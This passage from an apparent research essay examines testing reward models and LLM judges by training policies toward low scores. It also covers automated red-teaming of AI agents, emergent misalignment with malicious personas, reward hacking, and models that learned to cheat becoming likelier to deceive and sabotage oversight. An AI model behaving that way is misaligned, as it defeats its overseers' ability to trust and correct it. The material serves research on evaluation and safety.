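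A more direct remedy is to reward variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists earlier methods that reward novelty or difference from past attempts, and one that searches for good attacks across a range of categories. But a measure of variety is another judge that a policy can exploit. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents through the text they read, found that attackers could get such rewards by rewording a few strategies. The attackers' estimated coverage of attacks they hadn't seen stopped improving during training.

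PIPETTE's method keeps a dictionary of strategies and rewards attacks that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. It updates the dictionary during training because the attacker could also exploit this reward if the dictionary never changed. The method standardises each type of reward separately within a group before adding them up, which preserves the signal from each.

*Active Attacks* (2025) found that earlier methods for increasing variety still often narrowed to a few easy attacks after finding some that worked. Its method changes how much reward different attacks earn during training, which forces the attacker to look for new ones. This uncovered more varied failures and took only 6% more training time.

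The evidence on how well diversity rewards work is mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers trained from Qwen3-8B. Training made the attacks more effective, but the best trained models' successful attacks were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's. Adding a diversity reward helped in some cases, including on kinds of attack outside the training data, but made other runs collapse. Training an attacker for a single goal, with a detector's score as the reward, led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking.

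*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes conflicting results from training the attacker and target together, with one study reporting diverse attacks and another reporting a loss of diversity. It also notes that ordinary training on human feedback makes outputs less varied.

Inverted runs on a fixed judge should have the same problem. The GPT-2 accident produced only sexually explicit text, but the reward model may have scored other kinds of text nearly as low. Repeating a run from different starting prompts, or rewarding outputs for differing from those of earlier runs, would reveal more of the text that the judge scores low.

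### Bad advice that changes the whole model

A policy rewarded for bad outputs in one area may also behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. But another model had written those examples in full, so GPT-4o might have been copying something in them besides the security flaws.

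In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a reward alone could have the same effect. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini on code, health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 artificial prompts in each run. One grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and another rewarded secure code or accurate advice. They repeated the experiment with a version of o3-mini that had not had safety training.

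This resembles an inverted run that reverses the question instead of the score. The policy receives only a number for each answer, which gives it much less information about the desired behaviour than a complete example would.

The main test used 44 prompts mostly unrelated to the training task, such as a request for quick ways to make money or a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power did not count on its own. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% before training.

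Misalignment increased during training in many of the runs that rewarded bad answers and never appeared in those that rewarded good ones. This is strong evidence that the misalignment came from what the grader rewarded and not from reinforcement learning itself. Later versions of the models were also less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the last version that stayed below a limit on incoherent answers.

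The effect was stronger in the version without safety training, although the corresponding supervised experiments on GPT-4o showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own samples. If it rarely writes bad advice, the grader has little to reward. This may explain why the run training ordinary o3-mini to give inaccurate health advice collapsed without reaching a high reward or producing misalignment.

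The models' written reasoning suggests what training changed. Before training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training on bad answers, it sometimes mentioned other characters, including one with a "bad boy persona". In one example, the version that had no safety training and was rewarded only for insecure code answered a question about gender roles with sexist stereotypes.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o models on bad examples, then looked for the cause of their misaligned answers using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One feature was most active on offensive speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. This is better evidence of the cause than the models' own reasoning text, because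 the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change.

Their explanation is that a language model learns many characters from its original training text. Making a malicious or sarcastic character more prominent is an easy way for the model to write worse advice, but that character also has opinions about money, power and other people. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests testing whether this shift can occur without the model losing any of its ability to keep personas apart. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while preserving how the original answers questionnaires in different personas, then check whether the assistant still became harmful.

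### Can more training undo it?

The published reversal used a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

Wang and colleagues used supervised training to reverse the bad behaviour of a supervised model, but they did not show the same reversal for the models trained with rewards for bad answers. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly above their original level after 180 steps of corrective training. Training on the health advice was less effective than training on the secure code at stopping the model from writing insecure code. A low score on the 44 prompts therefore doesn't mean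 the model is back to its original state.

A model's internal features may reveal changes earlier than ordinary tests do. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature for offensive characters was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

If a flawed judge rewards cheating, a forward run can also change how a model behaves beyond the task, even if the developers never meant to reward bad answers. Models that learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they became more likely to deceive, invent facts and sabotage oversight.

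The joke runs may be less risky, since a dull joke isn't harmful like false medical advice. No one appears to have tested whether training a policy to write unfunny jokes causes emergent misalignment. A cautious experimenter would test for this and use the policy only to study the judge.

Emergent misalignment also makes an inverted run harder to interpret. If training on one set of prompts turns the policy into a generally malicious character, its answers to other prompts may reflect how that character writes rather than what the judge scores lowest. Comparing the judge's scores for those answers with its scores for other bad responses would distinguish the two explanations.

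### Remembering text in order to avoid it

RePULSe's main model learns to avoid bad text instead of writing it. But to make a particular text less likely, a model may have to memorise it, and later training might make it likely again. This matters if a low-reward example contains a secret, such as a bug in a company's code that the model found and exploited during training.

One experimenter tested this with Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. The secrets were 2,560 passwords, each 16 tokens long and built from an alphabet of 26 tokens. The experimenter first trained the model on random passwords, then on pairs of passwords, teaching it to make the secret one less likely than the other. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without sampling or a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement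 learning with a KL penalty.

The model then learned to produce 95% of the secret passwords after a "reverse" prefix, while the DPO training continued. The other 128 passwords had appeared only as text to avoid. If the model had learned a general rule that "reverse" means writing the forbidden passwords, those 128 should also have become more likely after the prefix.

They did, but only slightly. Across eight runs, the probability of each correct token was on average 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this makes the model about seven times as likely as random guessing to produce the whole password. But a random guess is right only once in about 4 × 10²² attempts, so nobody could use this model to recover a password.

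The result is statistically significant (*p* < 0.0003). New random passwords stayed slightly below chance, so measuring the probability at its peak doesn't alone explain the result. But the effect appeared only in some models, and only when fewer than 25% of the secret passwords were held out. It also required using the prefixes and freezing the first half of the network. The experimenter expected long reinforcement learning runs to give similar results but didn't test this.

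Jailbreaks are weak evidence for the same effect, because the model could often write the same harmful text before its safety training. The passwords, however, were new to Pythia, so it could only have learned them from examples it was supposed to avoid. The experimenter recommends that developers keep sensitive information out of all training data, including the examples with the lowest reward, or show that their models can't recover it.

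## How far can an inverted run test whether a judge measures quality?

If a judge's scores track quality, the outputs it scores lowest should be among the worst the policy can write. An inverted run finds the low-scoring outputs without anyone having to guess where the judge goes wrong. If people read them and find some good, the judge has failed this test.

Developers more often check a judge on a fixed set of examples. *RewardBench* (2024), for instance, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and a reward model passes an item if it scores the chosen response higher. Rare errors hardly affect the result. If a judge badly misjudges one output in 100,000, a set of 3,000 pairs has about a 6% chance of containing such an output, and a single wrong pair lowers the accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. But a policy that earns a high reward for such outputs can learn to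 produce them often.

Accuracy on fixed pairs is also a poor predictor of how well training against a reward model will work. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ widely in over-optimisation, where further training against the score stops improving quality or reduces it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can improve a policy much more slowly than one that orders most pairs wrongly. This happens when the accurate model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly identical scores.

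A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. For example, a judge that only counts spelling mistakes would pass, because an inverted run would train the model to write badly misspelled text, which most people would call bad. Yet the judge's scores have nothing to do with whether an answer is true or useful.

### Each direction checks one end of the scale

Consider two imaginary judges that each make one mistake.

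| Text | Share of the reference model's outputs | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 70% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | just under 20% | 9 | 9 |
| Strange and bad | 0.01% | **10** | 2 |
| Unusual and good | 0.01% | 9 | **0** |

Both judges rank terrible, average and good text correctly, so both would get a perfect score on a benchmark of ordinary text. An inverted run against judge P ends in terrible text, as it should, but a forward run exposes the error by ending in the strange bad text. Judge Q's error shows up only in an inverted run, because the forward run ends in good text.

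Even a run in the right direction reveals a judge's mistake only if the search goes far enough. By the formula for the ideal policy, the strange bad text overtakes good text in a forward run against judge P only when the penalty strength β is below about 0.13. In an inverted run against judge Q, the unusual good text overtakes terrible text only when β is below about 0.29. With β at 1, neither run would reveal either judge's mistake. Without training, it would take about 7,000 sampled outputs to have an even chance of seeing either mistake.

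*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a more general version of judge P. Each answer is either correct or wrong, and the judge's scores for each kind follow a normal distribution, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers then helps at first and later hurts, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The change comes at roughly

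$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, *n*\* is about 90. At that point, the best correct answer and the best wrong answer both score about 10.

The same calculation works for the lowest scores. If the correct answers have the larger standard deviation, the lowest-scoring of more than about *n*\* answers will tend to be correct, while the highest-scoring answers stay correct however large *n* becomes. So under these assumptions, unless the two standard deviations are equal, the judge eventually fails in exactly one direction. Nobody can know beforehand which, so it makes sense to test both.

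A normal run and an inverted run together still leave the middle of the scale untested. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, criticise the common practice of testing a reward by training a policy and watching what it does. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. A trained policy goes to A, so the error stays hidden until A is no longer available. An inverted run would expose the error at once, because it would go to B instead of C. But if a judge swapped the second and fourth of five options, the normal run would still end at the best option and the inverted run at the worst.

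Gleave and colleagues also point out that training can fail to optimise a good reward. An inverted run that ends in mediocre text may therefore reflect a weak search rather than a faulty judge. One can check this by having the judge score some much worse text. If it scores lower than anything the policy wrote, the search stopped too early.

### Do errors at the bottom matter?

Someone who only plans forward runs could object that an inverted run tests the wrong end of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a judge's errors affect the ideal policy of a forward run. In this calculation, true quality runs from 0 to 1, the reference model's outputs are spread evenly over that range, and the judge's errors change the order of the outputs. An output with score *u* then has a weight of *e*^(*u*/β) in the trained policy.

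With β at 0.1, their formula gives these results:

| Judge | Share of the reference model's outputs that the trained policy beats |
|---|---|
| Orders everything correctly | 90.0% |
| Reverses the worse half | 89.8% |
| Reverses the better half | 59.5% |

The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so the penalty doesn't distinguish them. In an inverted run, the weight becomes *e*^(−*u*/β), and the result depends almost entirely on the worse half. The run mostly finds errors that would have lowered a forward run's score by 0.2 points.

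This is a good reason not to use an inverted run as a safety check for a forward one. But the calculation assumes that equally good outputs get equal scores, so it doesn't cover judge Q. Judge Q's mistake may not lower the average quality of a forward run, since the policy can write other good text. But the mistake removes one kind of good answer, such as the factual answers about drugs that one reward model scored near the bottom, and for some prompts that may be the only good kind. Low scores also matter when developers use a judge to block responses or discard training data.

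### Three problems with very low scores

Many kinds of bad output tie at the bottom of a bounded scale. Comparing them in pairs avoids these ties, but it is less clear whether judges can tell which of two bad outputs is worse. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) took wrong answers from three language models and asked a model which of two was less wrong. Each task had its own measure of wrongness, such as how much longer a path was than the shortest one, or how many of three blanks were filled in correctly. GPT-4o's choices matched these measures 56.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 62.4% when the researchers counted only choices that stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped.

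Scoring each answer from 0 to 5 was more accurate, at 70.9%, but only for the tenth of the pairs with the widest gap in scores. Many wrong answers of different quality got the same score. These models are from 2024. Yao and colleagues found that models better at a task are also better at ranking wrong answers to it, so current judges probably do better. GPT-4o's accuracy was about a fifth lower on its own answers than on those of the other models, which is a reason to use different models as policy and judge.

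The judge's probabilities offer another way to break ties. For their non-reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues based the reward on the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, rather than on the whole number the judge would have written. If a judge gives one output a 0.9 probability of scoring 1 and a 0.1 probability of scoring 2, the average is 1.1. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, another output would average 1.01, though both would score 1 as whole numbers. A difference that small may only reflect noise, so it needs checking against pairwise comparisons.

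An inverted run that produces gibberish reveals little about whether the judge measures quality, because almost any judge would correctly give gibberish the lowest score. A strong KL penalty or a separate readability check can exclude it. With such a check and a scale from 1 to 10, the reward could be 11 minus the judge's score for readable outputs and 0 for unreadable ones. If three readable jokes score 4, 6 and 7 and a string of symbols scores 1, their rewards are 7, 5, 4 and 0. Without the check, the symbols would get the highest reward, 10.

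For code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass. For prose, it could be a minimum probability under an ordinary language model. Either check becomes part of the reward, so the policy may exploit it. The policy that wrote ugly code did this by adding comments. A strict check also excludes good text that looks odd, the kind of text that a judge like Q gets wrong.

The third problem is that reward models learn mostly from pairs of fluent responses, so their training data contains little very bad text. Adding comparisons between bad outputs might help. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one marked as better, and its share of correct answers rose by an average of 4.5 points across four tasks. This suggests that such pairs contain useful information, although the experiment trained a policy, not a judge.

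Having a judge score increasingly damaged versions of a text can show in advance how bad an output can get before the scores stop tracking quality. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to rewrite a text at six levels of damage, from 0 to 5, to test automatic measures of text quality. The same kind of rewrites could be used to test a judge. If its scores fall from level 0 to level 3 and then stay flat, an inverted run will reveal little once the policy's outputs are as bad as level 3.

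### A protocol for a fair test

A test that avoids most of these problems could go as follows:

1. Decide which result would count against the judge. It might be that people prefer the lowest-scoring outputs to outputs from the middle of the scale in more than 40% of comparisons.
2. Train one policy on the judge's scores and another on the reversed scores, with the same reference model, prompts and settings. Use neutral prompts that don't ask for bad output. As a control, ask the untrained reference model for bad output.
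3. Repeat both runs with at least three random seeds and several values of β, and save the policy at regular intervals.
4. Remove explanations, headings and comments about quality before the judge scores an output, so that a label such as "least funny joke" can't earn a reward.
5. Score samples from every saved policy with fresh judges that supplied none of the reward.
6. Have people rate a random sample without knowing the scores or which run produced each output. Mix in outputs from the reference model and from the middle of the judge's scale.
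7. Plot the judge's score against the human ratings for both directions.

The choice of seed matters most when many outputs tie for the judge's lowest score, because chance then decides which kind of bad text a run ends in. If three runs with different seeds end in three different kinds, the judge probably doesn't rate any one kind clearly worst.

Fresh judges can share the original judge's mistakes, as earlier gold judges did when they rated fake refusals highly. A more capable judge may not fix this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only an output with judges that also saw the material needed to check it. On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the best judge without that material had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where chance is 0.5, while the worst judge with it reached 0.775. A fresh judge of factual answers should therefore get the source documents, or it may repeat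 the original judge's mistakes.

A hundred human comparisons are enough to find a large error, because the standard error of the preference rate is then at most 5 percentage points. If people preferred the low-scoring output in 45 of 100 cases, the judge's ordering would clearly be unreliable for those outputs. It takes far more ratings to find a kind of good text that makes up only 1% of the policy's low-scoring outputs, so raters should also read anything that the fresh judges score highly.

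### Plotting the score against quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the template for such plots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the large one.

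Their horizontal axis is *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The judge's score keeps rising along it, while the gold score rises and then falls. Two formulas fit the gold score, one for picking the best of *n* outputs and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how fast the judge's errors offset that improvement. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β is the penalty strength.) If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the first formula gives a peak gain in quality of 1.25 points at *d* = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at *d* = 5.

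For picking the best of *n*, the divergence is known exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The peak in this example is therefore at *n* ≈ 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula still fitted, which is much better evidence for it than a fit to the data they used to choose it.

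Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than a policy with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of *n* for the same improvement, so curves from different methods aren't comparable on that axis. The curves look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the judge's score. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. If this also holds for inverted runs, the saved policies from one run with a weak penalty would show most of what several runs with stronger penalties would. Gao and colleagues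 warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so it is still worth running at least two values of β.

### What an inverted curve should look like

Gao and colleagues did only forward runs. In an inverted run, the gold score should fall with the judge's score. If the gold score levels off while the judge's score keeps falling, the judge no longer distinguishes bad from worse. If the gold score rises again, the policy has found good outputs that the judge underrates.

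Plain noise can't cause that rise. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The average quality of outputs with score *s* is then

$$E[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, outputs that score 4 points above or below average differ from average quality by only 2 points in the same direction. Quality therefore rises with score in a straight line, so a bend at only one end must have another cause.

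Gao and colleagues think the decline they saw came mostly from reward models failing on unfamiliar text. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the light-tailed errors they measured, which wouldn't cause a decline if the errors were independent of quality. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model also tend to have features that people dislike. The errors may not depend on quality in the same way at the bottom of the scale, so the shape of a forward curve doesn't predict the shape of an inverted one.

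One experiment showed that quality can fall sharply without a visible change in the judge's score. A small model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a classifier picked the one it scored highest out of *n*. As *n* grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. The experimenter then subtracted a tiny fraction of a stronger model's score from the classifier's, so that near-ties went to the solution the stronger model rated lower. The share of correct answers dropped sharply before the classifier's own score fell noticeably. A test for judge Q could do the reverse and look among the judge's lowest-scoring outputs for those that a stronger measure rates best.

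### How later work has changed the picture

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the results. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the square root of that divergence, fit about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithm is needed.

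*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the square-root rule for the judge's own score with an exact one. The proof is short. For the ideal policy π of a forward run, with reference model ρ, log(π/ρ) equals *r*/β minus a constant. Averaging this over the policy's outputs gives KL(π‖ρ), and averaging it over the reference model's outputs gives −KL(ρ‖π). Subtracting one average from the other removes the constant:

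$$E_\pi[r] - E_\rho[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. Replacing *r* with −*r* gives the drop in score for an inverted run. The paper also shows how to estimate the whole relation between KL divergence and score from the reference model's samples alone. This makes it possible to forecast both runs with little compute, although the forecast will leave out rare outputs. If a real policy falls well short of the forecast, it hasn't been fully optimised.

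Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The best of *m* random values from a normal distribution is about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean, and *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. Moving more than about log *M* nats from the reference model can't help, because the data contain no more information about which outputs are good. If only a fraction *p* of the responses are relevant to a given prompt, the limit is about log(*pM*). With 100,000 comparisons and *p* at 1%, that is 6.9 nats.

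Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and small reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, *M*, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the researchers picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log *M* explained 99.0%, and √*M* explained 80.3%. Only for the larger reward models did √log *M* fit clearly better than log *M*. Since √log *M* rises by just 40% over this range, 500 times as much data gives a modest improvement.

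Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and their theory assumes normally distributed quality. Since a normal distribution is symmetrical, the same bound applies to an inverted run. If the judge was trained on 100,000 comparisons and a run moves 20 nats away from the reference model, the run would mostly test how the judge extrapolates. That may be worth knowing, but it isn't evidence about how well the judge learned people's preferences.

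### Planting errors in good text

Damaging a good answer and checking whether the judge lowers its score takes much less compute than an inverted run. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4 Turbo write answers and then alter them in 22 ways, such as changing a date, using a wrong formula or ignoring the requested format. People checked the altered answers. The final set had 2,400, including 516 with changes that shouldn't affect the score.

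Five language models then popular as judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases on average. They did better with a reference answer. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the score reflects that explanation.

Later tests control the changes they make more closely. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines changes that should reverse a verdict with changes in layout or wording that shouldn't. *BabelJudge* (2026) adjusts the severity of each change, and one of its changes appends repeated sentences, which makes an answer both longer and worse. *MAWILE* (2026) changes the judge's instructions as well as the answers, and specifies the expected effect of each change in advance. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to check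 that each error could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians also check the errors.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a test that a judge can't pass by finding fault with everything. The test plants 120 defects in solution steps, half of them one-digit slips and half conceptual errors. A judge sees each step with and without the defect, and gets credit only if it flags the defective version and not the other. In another part of the benchmark, judges accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps in most models' responses, even though they showed no bias towards models from their own family.

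Testing a judge with planted errors requires no training, and the right verdict is known from the start. It also covers the middle of the scale, which forward and inverted runs both miss. But it only covers faults somebody thought of, and nobody would have planted scrambled tokens that outscore GPT-5 or an essay refusal that cites an invented rule. It therefore makes sense to start with planted errors and save the training runs for judges that pass.

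### Measuring the distance between two rewards

One can also compare a judge with a gold measure directly. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes differences between two rewards that can't affect the best policy. For a language model that writes one response per prompt, this roughly means subtracting each prompt's average score. It then calculates the correlation *c* between the two rewards over a broad sample and converts it into a distance:

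$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, and uncorrelated ones have a distance of 0.71. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the distance unchanged. This holds only for positive scaling factors. Doubling every score has no effect, but reversing the sign produces a reward with a correlation of −1 with the original and a distance of 1 from it, the maximum.

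EPIC calculates the distance between a judge and a gold measure from their correlation, which stays the same if both change sign. It therefore can't show whether a judge's errors are at the top or the bottom of its ratings. Rare errors also have little effect on the distance, because it is an average over all the outputs. For example, if judge P is right about everything except the strange text, which deserves 0, its distance from the true quality is only about 0.02 with the shares in the table.

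Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much quality a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But this limit grows in proportion to the largest ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability in the sample. If the sample comes from the reference model and the policy has moved 10 nats away, that ratio is at least 22,000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC doesn't limit the loss relative to the total reward available, and that a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large worst-case loss.

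A broader sample would include more strange text, but it would create another problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. For a judge of text, the training runs are meant to find those inaccurate values, and averaging over random samples is a poor way to find them.
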